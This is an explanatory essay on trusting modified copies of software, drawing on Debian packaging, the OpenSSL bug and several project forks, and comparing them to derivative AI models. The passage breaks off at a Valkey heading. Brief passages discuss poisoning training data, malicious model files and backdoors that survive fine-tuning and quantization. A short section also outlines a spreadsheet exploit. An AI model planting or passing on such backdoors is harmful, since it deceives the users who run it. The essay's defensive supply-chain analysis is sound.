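# Trusting modified copies: what software forks, package signing and reproducible builds can teach about derivative AI models

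## What is being trusted when software or a model is copied and changed?

A derivative AI model is made from another model by training it further, blending it with others or compressing it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that people who run AI on their own computers typically load a compressed copy, which is one kind of derivative, and that whoever compressed it is usually not the organisation that trained the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's ancestry.

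Most people run programs that a Linux distribution, a company or a stranger has altered and repackaged since the author released them. Over some thirty years, software users have developed methods for deciding which copies deserve trust, though some of these methods have failed, occasionally badly. Whether the rest will work for models depends on what a model file is and what a user wants to know about it.

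### Source code, builds, hashes and signatures

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer executes and that few people can read. The build is the process that turns source code into a finished file. Its result can depend on the compiler's version, its settings and even the language setting of the machine, so two honest people who build the same source code may get different files. The Reproducible Builds project works to remove such differences. According to its *Definitions* page, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit.

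A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters, called its hash. The source archive for version 8.7.1 of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, is 4.5 MB, and its hash is 64 characters beginning with f91249c8. According to the Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes. Hashes don't show how much two files differ, because changing one byte alters the hash as thoroughly as changing a million.

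A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer creates the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to check that the secret key was used. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The user still has to know whose key it is. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and signs its releases, writes in *Verified curl* (2024) that his signatures should at least show that a release was made with the same keys as earlier ones, "which should with a reasonable probability be me".

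A package is a program bundled with what a computer needs to install it. Anyone may publish packages in an open registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), usually without prior review. A distribution such as Debian or Fedora is an operating system that its members assemble from thousands of other people's programs, and each package has a maintainer, a named person or team responsible for it. The project being copied is upstream, and whoever copies it, changes the copy and passes it on is downstream. Most downstream copies keep incorporating new upstream versions. A fork also begins as a copy but continues as an independent project, as the office suite LibreOffice did when it split from OpenOffice.org.

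### Weights, and what people do to them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little as it processes an enormous quantity of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, though often not the training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare the weights to a cake, which nobody can take apart to recover exactly what went in and how the baker baked it.

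Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, go through the ways of making one model from another. They differ in what the new file inherits:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing checkpoint on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It can change every weight.
- An adapter leaves the parent's weights alone and keeps the changes in a small separate file, which the user loads on top; LoRA is the common kind. It belongs to the exact checkpoint on which its maker trained it, and on another version the behaviour is undefined.
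- A merge combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. It has several parents.
- Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student takes over behaviour without copying any weights.
- Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits.

Quantization matters most on a laptop. Seven billion weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. In the common GGUF file format, the converter divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called the code, for each weight. The software then reads each weight back as roughly scale times code. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.103 becomes code 5 and comes back as 0.10. The quantized model has different weights but should behave almost like the original.

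### Origin, correspondence and soundness

A user who downloads one of these files may want to know who published it (origin), whether the publisher made it from the declared inputs, such as a given version of the source code or a given parent model (correspondence), and whether those inputs and the result are safe to use (soundness). For models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concerns, including the question "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?"

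It is easy to have one of the three without the others. Suppose four people each download a file named curl-8.19.0.tar.xz, check Stenberg's signature, and rebuild the archive from curl's public source code to see whether the bytes match.

| What happened to the file | Origin: is the signature valid? | Correspondence: does the rebuild match? | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | As good as curl's source code |
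| An intruder replaced it on the download server | No | No | Unknown |
| Malware on Stenberg's computer added code before he signed | Yes | No | Bad |
| A contributor hid a backdoor in the source code and the reviewers missed it | Yes | Yes | Bad |

The fourth file passes every automated check that a downloader can run. Stenberg writes in *How to verify a curl release* (2024) that the rebuild confirms that the contents of the project's repository reached the archive unaltered, "Nothing more, nothing less", and that people have to review the repository itself.

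A file can also become unsafe without anyone attacking it. In *Don't trust, verify* (2026) and the posts around it, Stenberg describes rmt_curl, a package on NuGet, Microsoft's open registry for .NET programmers. A stranger had built curl 7.51.0, released in November 2016, and uploaded it. As far as anyone knows, the copy is faithful, but it has 64 known vulnerabilities, and people were still downloading it almost 1,000 times a week. When Stenberg reported it, Microsoft replied that the package's owner was responsible for it.

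Industry standards mostly deal with the first two questions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a producer protects the path from source code to user. It relies on provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where a file was built, from what, and by which process. Its specification does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately ship malicious software.

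### A program's journey from author to laptop

curl runs on tens of billions of devices, by Stenberg's estimate, and its path to one laptop shows how many hands can touch a program.

Curl's source code starts in git, the system that records every change to it. A contributor could slip in something harmful there, or an intruder could take over a trusted developer's account. SLSA's list of known cases includes similar attacks: a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap redirected money to himself, and an intruder added two malicious commits to the source code of the programming language PHP. Anyone can read the changes to curl, but in practice users rely on the project, which reviews all proposed changes, runs more than two hundred automated jobs on each one, and bans unreadable binary files from the repository.

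Stenberg then packs the source code into a release archive, known as a tarball, and signs it. He or his computer could add something at this point. Since version 8.8.0 the project has supplied a script that repeats the packing from git and compares the result with the released tarball. In a mailing-list message of May 2026, Stenberg wrote that the script is meant to detect whether he has gone rogue or someone has tampered with his tools. curl's *Verify* page advises users to read the script before trusting it. Stenberg writes that he cannot say who the independent checkers are, or whether they exist.

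Next the tarball sits on a website and on the servers of an outside delivery company. If an intruder swaps it there, users who check the signature will detect the change. In the Codecov case on SLSA's list, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where customers downloaded it directly.

Most Linux users never touch the tarball, because they get the program from a distribution, which changes it first. Debian's *curl* tracker page lists the maintaining team and three individuals who upload the package. Debian's stable edition keeps curl 8.14.1 and adds repairs to it, while the newest package on the same page is a release candidate of 8.24.0. In a 2026 request to update the stable package, Debian's packagers listed 13 known vulnerabilities that their patches would close, and reported that all 1,706 of curl's own tests passed afterwards. So Stenberg never released the version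 of curl on a Debian laptop, and his signature covers only the archive the packagers started from.

At this step, the user can check how Debian's version differs from the original. PureOS, a distribution that reuses Debian's work, lists four files on its page for *curl* 8.7.1: the original 4.5 MB archive, Stenberg's signature for it, a short description file, and a separate 57 kB archive with everything that Debian added. Anyone can open the smaller archive and read it.

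Debian's machines then compile the source code into a binary. A compromised build machine could insert code that appears in no source file, as happened at the software company SolarWinds. The only direct way to check for this is for someone else to repeat the build and compare the results. The binary then reaches the laptop through mirrors, which are servers that copy Debian's archive, and the installer checks it against Debian's chain of signatures, normally without any action by the user. In *curl verification* (2026), Stenberg wrote that people who install curl from a distribution, and so don't have the tarball, presumably trust the packagers to have verified it.

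### A model's journey from developer to laptop

A company might train and publish a model with seven billion weights, a hobbyist might fine-tune it for medical questions, and a third person might convert the fine-tuned version to run on laptops.

The company collects text and trains the model on it. Someone could plant harmful examples in the data, and Cesarano and Monperrus cite an estimate that poisoning a web-scale dataset can cost as little as $60. An intruder could also tamper with the training run. The user can check little of this, because the data is usually private and retraining the model would be very expensive even with the data.

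A company that uploads a model's weights may sign their hashes, so that an altered download fails the check, as an altered tarball does. Loading a model can also be dangerous in the same way as running ordinary software. In February 2024 researchers found roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face with hidden programs that ran on any machine that loaded them. Such programs are in the file's packaging, so a person can look for them without understanding the weights.

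When a hobbyist downloads a company's model, trains it on medical text and uploads it under a new name, every weight may change slightly. The new file's hash then doesn't match the parent's, and the company's signature no longer applies. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of how to recognise related models, describes this as normal, because fine-tuning, merging and compressing all produce models that hashes cannot connect to their parent. Users must instead rely on what the uploader declares. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* tells uploaders to name the parent in a field called base_model, and the site classifies the relation as adapter, merge, quantized or finetune. *modelDNA* describes the resulting family tree as "almost entirely on the honor system" and cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent.

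A model's declared parent can be wrong even when its publisher is known. Reflection-70B was marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, but the claims did not hold up when volunteers compared its weights with those of other models. Its origin was clear enough, but the model did not match its makers' description.

The user would be better off if the hobbyist had published an adapter. The parent model would stay unchanged, so its hash could still match the company's, and one small file would hold the whole change, much as Debian's 57 kB archive does. But the adapter contains numbers that nobody can read the way they can read a patch in Debian's archive. An ordinary fine-tune does not keep the change separate at all, because it alters the parent's own weights.

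The converter turns the fine-tuned weights into a 16-bit GGUF file and then into a 4-bit one. Hugging Face advises uploaders to keep such copies in a separate repository that links to the original. Liu and Tsai list what goes into the 4-bit file besides the weights: the rounding recipe, calibration statistics that indicate which weights matter most, the software and hardware used for the conversion, and accompanying parts such as the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process. The converter can alter any of these, or the weights.

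A signature from the converter would prove who published the 4-bit file, but not that the conversion was faithful, since a dishonest converter can also sign a doctored file. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion from the same inputs and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai point out that a faithful conversion of malicious weights would still pass this check. If the hobbyist planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger brings out), an honest converter would pass it on to the user's laptop, and the user would have to test the model or trust the hobbyist.

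### The claim that weights cannot be compared or audited

Cesarano and Monperrus state the pessimistic view most clearly. They divide files into symbolic ones, such as source code and configuration, whose behaviour follows from logic that a person can inspect, and trained ones, whose behaviour comes from data, optimisation and chance. Engineers can list the lines that differ between two versions of a symbolic file, audit them and verify the result by hash. They argue that engineers cannot do any of this meaningfully for trained files.

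Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training is hard to verify because of randomness. Small numerical differences, for example from the order in which graphics chips finish their work, build up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. If an intruder plants a backdoor during training, an outsider who repeats the training cleanly will get a different hash, but the hash would have differed anyway, so the mismatch is no evidence of tampering. Signed provenance does not help if the intruder controls the system that signs. Cesarano and Monperrus make an exception for steps they regard as deterministic, such as quantization, where they expect ordinary hash checks to work.

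Nobel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at collaboration. Software projects improve through pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose merging into the original. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently propose an improvement to weights without being able to predict its effect, which requires the training data. For the same reason, they deny that a fine-tune is a fork. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built the equivalent of Llama 3 from Llama 2's weights, whereas Apple could build its Darwin operating system on open-source software because it had the source code.

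None of these authors doubts that a hash can identify a weight file, so they do not dispute origin. They deny that a user can establish correspondence or soundness from it. They would be wrong about correspondence if outsiders could regenerate a published derivative from its declared parent, or identify its parent from the weights alone. To refute them on soundness, someone would have to find in the weights a change of behaviour that the publisher had not disclosed.

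## How does a Linux distribution vouch for software it did not write?

The version of curl on a Debian laptop is a modified copy, and almost none of its users know the people who modified it. Debian's case for trusting those people is that it knows who they are, publishes every change they make, and can replace a bad package on any machine that takes updates.

### How people earn the right to upload

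Anyone may prepare a package for Debian, but only certain people can upload it to the archive, the central store from which Debian's users install software. A newcomer needs a sponsor, an existing member who checks the package, helps to fix problems and uploads it when satisfied. Debian still records the newcomer as the maintainer, so the newcomer is responsible for the package.

A newcomer with a history of good packages can apply to become a Debian Maintainer, a role that Debian created in 2007 for people who upload particular packages without a sponsor. According to the Debian Wiki, applicants create a signing key, and at least one Debian Developer (a full member) signs it to confirm that it belongs to them. A Developer who knows the applicant's work then sends a recommendation to a mailing list. Under the wiki's instructions, a recommendation that praises "a great job" should explain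 what the job was and why it earned trust. Other members have four days to object. Once accepted, a Maintainer can upload only the packages that a Developer has named, and Debian retires any Maintainer who uploads nothing during a whole release cycle.

Debian Developers can upload any package in the archive, so the requirements are stricter. According to Debian's *Step 1*, a guide for applicants, at least two Developers must have signed the applicant's key. Debian advises applicants to meet a Developer in person to get a signature. If distance makes that impossible, they can instead provide a scanned passport or driving licence signed with their key. Applicants who want upload rights should have maintained packages for at least six months. They also need an advocate, and an application manager tests their knowledge of Debian's rules. According to Debian's *Checklist for Application Managers*,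 the manager should submit a final report with a log of every discussion with the applicant. Debian's account managers decide whether to accept the applicant.

Debian's keyrings hold the public keys of everyone who passes its admission process. Its archive software accepts an upload only if one of these keys signed it, and anyone can download the keyrings to see whose keys they are. Admission is evidence of identity and competence, but weaker evidence of good intentions, since a patient and skilled attacker could do six months of good work. The person who planted the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz spent about two years earning trust in that project.

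### From a signed upload to the user's machine

An ordinary user never sees the maintainer's signature. The manual of APT, the program that installs packages on Debian, describes a chain of checks in which Debian's signature replaces the maintainer's:

1. The maintainer signs the upload. Usually it contains only source code, which Debian's machines then compile.
2. The archive software checks the signature against the keyrings and strips it off. It computes a hash of each finished package and writes the hash into an index called Packages.
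3. It computes a hash of every Packages index and writes these into a single file called Release.
4. Debian signs the Release file with its archive key.
5. The user's machine downloads the Release file and checks the signature with a copy of the archive's public key, which came with the operating system.
6. It then downloads the Packages index and compares its hash with the one in Release. Finally it downloads the package and compares its hash with the one in Packages.

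Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt* works through an example with a game called uqm. The Packages index lists the game's file with a size of 580,558 bytes and a hash that begins with 864ec615. If an intruder changed the game on a mirror, its hash would no longer match. The intruder could edit the index as well, but then the index would not match its own hash in Release, which begins with 6b05b392. An intruder who edited Release too would need Debian's secret key to sign it again. (The example uses MD5, an old hash function for which people have since learned to construct matching files. APT now supports newer ones.)

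The signature on Release matters because the other checks in this chain depend on that file. Debian's developers added the code to check the signature in 2003, and Debian began to adopt it in 2005. Until then, a user's machine compared hashes but could not check the Release file itself, so whoever controlled a mirror could have replaced a package and changed all the hashes to match.

The chain still leaves Debian itself as a single point of failure. According to APT's manual, the chain protects against tampering on the network or on a mirror, but not against an intruder who takes over the master server or steals the signing key. The manual also warns that trusting an archive is different from trusting that its packages contain no malicious code. The user's machine confirms only that Debian accepted a package, and the user must trust Debian for the rest. This is a weaker guarantee than the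 one in the Debian Handbook, which describes the chain as a tamper-proof seal showing that a package comes from its official maintainer. The benefit of relying on Debian is that a user can trust the archive's keys instead of looking up a different key for each of thousands of packages.

Users can add other archives and their keys. APT then accepts whatever the owners of those keys sign, and Debian's admission rules no longer protect the user.

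### From unstable to stable

A person who wants to add a new program to Debian first announces the plan, and the archive administrators examine the first upload by hand. Later versions usually go automatically into an edition called unstable, whose users act as the first testers.

Twice a day, a script moves packages from unstable to testing, the next edition. A package must first spend 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable, depending on how urgent the update is. It must also work with the packages already in testing and not introduce any new bug serious enough to delay a release. Before each release, Debian stops these automatic moves, and the packages in testing eventually become the new stable edition, which Debian recommends for anyone who wants a secure server.

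The waiting period catches faults that somebody notices within a few days. It doesn't replace reading the code, and Debian's maintainers may not read all of it. The *Managing Packages* chapter of Debian's handbook for developers advises them to inspect the full difference between the old and new upstream versions "if possible". If the difference is too long to review thoroughly, they can look at statistics on its size and watch for warning signs, such as unexpected use of the network or unreadable binary files. Debian vouches that a competent person handled the update, which is much weaker than vouching for every line.

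Debian's own changes are much easier to follow, because most packages, including curl's, keep them in a separate file. The maintainer must also describe each change in a changelog, which the installer places on the user's machine with the program.

Once an edition is stable, Debian tries to change as little as possible because people rely on its exact behaviour, but flaws keep turning up. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports a 2025 talk by Debian developer Samuel Henrique, who counted 40,274 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities across all software in 2024. Debian had to work out which of them affected its packages. It fixed 2,046 and issued 255 security advisories for the stable edition. *Debian Security Team presentation* (Perez, 2018) put the team that coordinates this work at about ten people, five of them really active.

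The Debian security team prefers the package's regular maintainer to prepare a repair, and steps in if the maintainer can't or won't. The repair is usually a backport, the smallest change that closes the hole, applied to the old version. In Henrique's example, Debian's stable edition has version 4 of a program, the previous stable edition has version 3, and version 5 fixes a flaw in both. Moving everyone to version 5 might break the way they work, so Debian repairs versions 3 and 4.

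This confuses people who judge safety by the version number, and it causes some security scanners to report flaws that Debian has already fixed. Debian sometimes leaves a flaw alone because repairing it would be too risky or because nobody could exploit it in practice. The security team supports each stable edition for three years, and a separate long-term support project adds two more.

Backporting keeps a distribution's copy of a program maintained, unlike rmt_curl, the abandoned copy of curl on NuGet. It also means that packagers keep editing code they may understand less well than its authors do.

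### Archives where anyone may publish

The open registries npm and PyPI skip most of this. Authors can attach evidence of who published a file, but no sponsor looks at the package first and no release team decides whether it is ready. Registry staff generally remove malicious packages after someone has detected them. Hugging Face works in much the same way for models.

The open arrangement lets authors publish without persuading a volunteer to package their work, and it gives users the newest version without an intermediary who might break it. A curated archive can offer only what its volunteers have time to maintain, often in versions that are years old.

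The difference is clearest when a package becomes unsafe or its owner disappears. Microsoft left rmt_curl to its owner, but Debian's security team can repair a package without waiting for the maintainer. Another contributor can take over a neglected package by publicly announcing the plan, waiting 21 days for the maintainer to object, and then uploading a new version with a delay of at least seven more days. If nobody wants the package, Debian can remove it from the archive and record the reason.

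Henrique raised the same concern about editor extensions and other software from what he called "random corners of the internet". He accepted that people need such software, but asked whether they would notice a vulnerability in it or ever install the fix.

### The OpenSSL change of 2006

Debian's arrangements failed badly with OpenSSL, a library that supplies encryption to web servers, remote-login programs and much else. To make a secret key, OpenSSL needs numbers that nobody can guess, so it mixes unpredictable data into a pool and draws its random numbers from that pool.

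In April 2006, as Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, recounts, a Debian user reported a problem with Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors in programs. Valgrind complained that OpenSSL was using memory that no program had yet filled with a value. LWN, a news site for Linux users, traced the complaints to two places in one file, at lines 247 and 467. The instruction was the same in both:

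`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The instruction mixes the contents of a buffer, a stretch of memory, into the random-number calculation. At line 467, the buffer held whatever data was already in memory, which OpenSSL did not need. OpenSSL's developers had already marked that line so that people using Purify, a memory-checking tool, could leave it out. At line 247, the same instruction fed the random-number pool the unpredictable data that everything else depended on. A commenter on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008) pointed out that the user's report had concerned only line 467. Debian's packager, Kurt Roeckx, removed the instruction in both places, so the function that feeds the pool no longer added data to it.

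Roeckx had asked OpenSSL's developers beforehand. A message signed ASK on a cryptography mailing list quotes him proposing to disable both lines and adding, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Andres P (2010), on an Arch Linux mailing list, reports that the OpenSSL developer Ulf Möller replied on 1 May 2006 that he favoured the change if it would stop Valgrind's warnings.

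After the flaw became public, an OpenSSL developer claimed his team would have laughed at the patch if they had seen it. Debian's defenders replied that Roeckx had asked and had received a careless answer. The exchange supports Edge's view that the two projects failed to work together. Roeckx went ahead with a change whose effect he admitted he did not understand, and nobody at OpenSSL who could have understood it looked closely at the code.

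With the real data gone, the only varying input was the process ID, according to Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008). The operating system gives this number to each running program, and at the time it went no higher than 32,768 by default. Debian's program for making remote-login keys could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, as *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008) explains. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) also accounts for differences between kinds of computer and puts the total at 294,912 keys for each key size. An attacker could generate all of these in advance and try them one by one.

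The changed package entered unstable on 17 September 2006 and later passed into testing and stable. Nobody reported the flaw until Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, found that the numbers were predictable. Debian published its advisory on 13 May 2008, almost twenty months after the upload. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a user recalls noticing the symptom nearly a year before Bello's discovery but not reporting it.

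Every signature in Debian's chain was valid during those months. The package came from an admitted member, the archive software correctly accepted it, and users' machines confirmed that they had received exactly what Debian sent. The two deleted lines were public among Debian's other changes, where an expert could have found the mistake, but publishing a change doesn't ensure that an expert will review it.

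The public record did help with the repair. The advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), could name the first bad version and the date it appeared. It came with corrected packages and announced a program for detecting weak keys and instructions for replacing them. Keys made with GnuPG, which Debian uses to sign its archive, were not affected, so people could trust the new packages.

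Installing the corrected package did not repair keys that the faulty one had already made, so Weimer advised users to recreate them all. He also advised treating any key of one common type, DSA, as compromised if it had been used for signing on an affected machine, even if it was made elsewhere, because each DSA signature depends on a fresh secret number. People had also copied weak keys to computers that did not run Debian.

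Debian can withdraw a flawed package quickly, but owners had to replace the keys they had made with it, and many never did. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily after the announcement and found vulnerable certificates on 751 of them. Their paper, *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), describes the rate of repair as extremely slow. Heninger cites a 2013 survey that found weak Debian keys on 31,111 computers that accept remote logins. The user who kept quiet about the symptom wrote in 2024 that attackers were still exploiting the flaw.

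### Who answers for a changed Firefox?

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had been worried about modified copies of its own software in the same year. Firefox's licence lets anyone change and redistribute the code, but the name and logo are trademarks, so Mozilla can decide who uses them. Debian shipped the browser with its own patches under the name Firefox, but left out the official logo because the logo's copyright terms did not meet Debian's definition of free software.

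In February 2006, Mike Connor of Mozilla objected in Debian's public bug tracker, saying that Debian should use the Firefox name and logo together or not at all. Later that year, he added that Mozilla expected to approve Debian's changes before they went out under the Firefox name. The concern was reasonable, because if a packager's patch made the browser crash or opened a security hole, users would blame Firefox, and Mozilla's engineers would receive complaints about code they had never seen.

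Debian could not accept the logo's terms without breaking its own rules. Prior approval was also hard to reconcile with how Debian supports its stable edition. Mozilla stopped fixing old versions of Firefox long before Debian stopped shipping them, so Debian's packagers had to backport fixes themselves, sometimes urgently. They did not want another organisation to be able to delay a security update.

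Debian therefore kept Firefox's code but gave up the name. From late 2006, it called its browser Iceweasel, and it renamed Mozilla's email program, Thunderbird, to Icedove. Debian could now change the browser as it liked, and anyone who ran Iceweasel could see that Debian was responsible for it. But users had to learn an unfamiliar name for a browser almost the same as Firefox, which made it harder to know what they were running.

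The arrangement lasted for about ten years. In 2016, Sylvestre Ledru, a Mozilla employee and Debian developer, proposed bringing back the Firefox name. Mozilla accepted that Debian's patches did not harm the browser's quality, and the logo's licence was no longer an obstacle. By then, Debian's stable edition was also following the versions of Firefox that Mozilla supports for an extended period. Debian's packagers no longer had to backport most fixes on their own, so their copy had become much closer to Mozilla's.

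## Why did some forks win their parent project's users while others lost them?

Debian's Iceweasel stayed so close to Firefox that Debian could eventually rename it Firefox. A true fork is developed separately, so users choose between two programs that began as the same code. LibreOffice split from OpenOffice.org in 2010 and won its Linux users. Libav split from the video software FFmpeg in 2011, won Debian's users, and lost them in 2015. Valkey split from the database Redis in 2024 and has replaced it in some distributions.

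In the two older cases, distributions switched their users to the project with more active developers and quicker security fixes. When users chose for themselves, a familiar name often mattered more.

### LibreOffice and OpenOffice

OpenOffice.org began in 2000, when Sun Microsystems published the source code of an office suite it had bought. Some contributors wanted faster development than Sun allowed. From 2007, according to Linux Magazine's *LibreOffice vs OpenOffice*, they ran a semi-official fork called Go-oo. Linux distributions were already using Go-oo before LibreOffice existed, as the LWN commenter cesarb (2011) pointed out in *OpenOffice is dead. Long live LibreOffice*.

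Oracle then bought Sun, and contributors came to doubt its support for the project. On 28 September 2010 a group of them launched The Document Foundation, an independent organisation meant to fulfil "the promise of independence written in the original charter" (The Document Foundation, 2010). They invited Oracle to join and donate the OpenOffice.org name, and called the software LibreOffice in the meantime. LWN's *Announcements* page listed Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu), Google, Novell and Red Hat among the supporters.

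The first test version of LibreOffice was "basically a rebranded version of Go-oo", according to Linux Magazine's *LibreOffice*. Many Linux users had already been running Go-oo, which came from the same developers, for years, so the name changed more for them than the program did.

In June 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice, including its name, to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, rather than to the fork's new foundation. Apache now had the well-known name, but Linux Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?* reports that the fork had most of the developers.

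Apache's version of OpenOffice depended heavily on IBM programmers, who seem to have left in 2014. Byfield, in *LibreOffice, OpenOffice, and rumors of unification*, compared the two projects over one month soon after OpenOffice's August 2014 release. Four people made nine commits (recorded changes to the code) to OpenOffice. LibreOffice had 103 authors, and its main branch alone received 1,503 commits.

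In September 2016 Dennis Hamilton, who then led the OpenOffice project, wrote that retiring it was "a serious possibility". He was particularly worried about having to announce vulnerabilities without an update that fixed them.

### Flaws that stayed open

Apache did not retire OpenOffice, but in March 2025 its security team rated the project's health "amber" because three security issues were more than a year old and nobody had fully assessed some others (Apache Software Foundation, *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes March 19, 2025*, 2025).

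LibreOffice's developers used the minutes to warn people against OpenOffice. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but Apache's security team confirmed the central claim to the German publisher heise. Earlier minutes suggested that the flaws had been open since at least November 2023, according to heise's *Because of security vulnerabilities*. LibreOffice's developers also accused Apache of faking activity with trivial edits. Apache did not comment on this, though its spokesman noted that OpenOffice still had an active management committee. heise found that recent code changes were mostly corrected typos and adjusted translations.

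Apache OpenOffice was slow, but it could still publish repairs. In November 2025, almost two years after its previous release, it published version 4.1.16, which fixed seven vulnerabilities. Five of them had allowed a document to load remote content without asking the user.

A flaw that turned up in both suites in 2026 gives a more direct comparison. IlSoftware.it's *LibreOffice e OpenOffice* explains how an attacker could exploit it in Calc, the spreadsheet program that both suites include:

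1. The attacker prepares a spreadsheet that takes some of its data from a database file on a remote server.
2. The database file names a driver, a piece of Java code for connecting to the database, and gives a remote address for it.
3. When the victim opens the spreadsheet, Calc downloads the driver and runs it. The usual warning about macros never appears.

The attack works only if Java is switched on. The Document Foundation fixed the flaw in LibreOffice 26.2.5 and 26.8.0, while Apache could only advise OpenOffice users to switch Java off until version 4.1.17 was ready. That version fixed 13 vulnerabilities, including this one, which was rated critical, according to OpenNET's *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода* (8 November 2026). By then LibreOffice was two maintenance updates past its own fix, having reached 26.2.7 on 3 November, according to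 The Document Foundation's *LibreOffice 26.2.7 is available for download* (2026).

The gap has sometimes been much longer. Genbeta's *Hay quien sigue recomendando OpenOffice* describes a flaw that let attackers run code through OpenOffice. The flaw was made public in 2021, seven years after LibreOffice had fixed it.

OpenOffice is still being developed, however. Version 4.1.17 added new features, and the developers have dropped the planned version 4.2 to work on OpenOffice 5, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenOffice 4.1.17 è disponibile*.

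### Libav and FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a set of programs and libraries for reading and converting audio and video, and many media players are built on it. In 2011 some of its developers left to start a fork called Libav, which Debian adopted. Debian's users could still type the command `ffmpeg`, but it ran Libav's version and printed a warning that the program was deprecated. One LWN reader later recalled that this was misleading, because FFmpeg's own developers were still working on FFmpeg.

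Many people expected FFmpeg to disappear without Debian and Ubuntu, and Greffrath (2015), in *Select provider of libav\*, libraries*, recalled predictions that it would be gone within months. But by 2014 it was doing well enough that Debian's members debated bringing it back.

Debian could have shipped both FFmpeg and Libav, as it does with many rival programs. But media libraries have to process files from strangers, and both had a long record of security problems. Corbet (2015) reports in *Why Debian returned to FFmpeg* that Debian's security team did not think it could keep up with patching both. The debate ended in 2014 without a decision and started again in April 2015. On 8 July, Treglia (2015) announced in *Debian to switch back to ffmpeg* that Debian would return to FFmpeg.

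The best evidence came from Mateusz Jurczyk, a security engineer at Google who had been fuzzing both FFmpeg and Libav for about three and a half years. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately damaged files to see which ones make it fail. He reported the failures to both projects. FFmpeg's developers had fixed every one, and his tests could no longer find new bugs there. Libav still had hundreds, although he had repeatedly sent its developers the files that triggered them. Jurczyk belonged to neither project and tested both in the same way, so his comparison is hard to dismiss as rivalry.

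FFmpeg's supporters in Debian collected more examples in the Debian Wiki's *Why Debian should switch to FFmpeg*. FFmpeg had fixed a memory error in one video decoder on 2 June 2012, and Libav's current code still contained it exactly three years later. When someone reported a crash to both projects, FFmpeg fixed it within two days, while Libav had not replied after two months. These examples were chosen to argue for one side, but they fit Jurczyk's results.

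Libav had fixed several flaws only because Moritz Mühlenhoff of Debian's security team had asked FFmpeg's lead developer, Michael Niedermayer, for the files that triggered them and then tested Libav himself. Mühlenhoff said his team could accept either library, but he preferred FFmpeg because Libav had too few people.

Reinhard Tartler, who maintained Libav in Debian, defended the fork. He said Niedermayer had more time and published patches quickly, whereas Libav's developers first tried to understand each problem and often found a better place to fix it. Libav was also cleaning up code and interfaces inherited from FFmpeg, and Tartler thought a slower, more careful project suited a distribution.

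His argument was reasonable, but it didn't help users whose copy still had a known security hole. Tartler first said that Libav was keeping up on security, but later withdrew the claim. He finally wrote that he couldn't call Libav superior and no longer had time to maintain it as he had before.

Treglia (2015) had also defended Libav in May, pointing out that its developers still maintained the versions in Debian's stable edition and the one before it. But Libav's developers had already announced that 0.8.17, the version in the older edition, would be the last of its series. FFmpeg's developers had updated their much older 0.5 series in November 2014.

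Tartler's main worry about FFmpeg was that it depended on one man, Niedermayer, who made 1,831 commits between September 2014 and the middle of 2015. The next three people on FFmpeg's list were Libav developers, whose work FFmpeg had copied. Excluding Niedermayer and the Libav developers, FFmpeg's ten other leading contributors made 1,071 commits, close to the 1,157 by Libav's top fifteen. FFmpeg might therefore have remained about as active as Libav if Niedermayer had left, although we can't tell from commit counts whether anyone else understood the code well enough to replace him. Debian switched to FFmpeg even though, according to Corbet, nobody in the project had a real answer to Tartler.

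Other projects were also returning to FFmpeg or considering it. GStreamer, another widely used media system, had just switched its internal copy back to FFmpeg. The day after Debian's announcement, Eggleton (2015) asked in *RFC* whether OpenEmbedded, a toolkit for building Linux systems for small devices, should switch back too. Libav made its last release in 2018.

### Valkey and Redis

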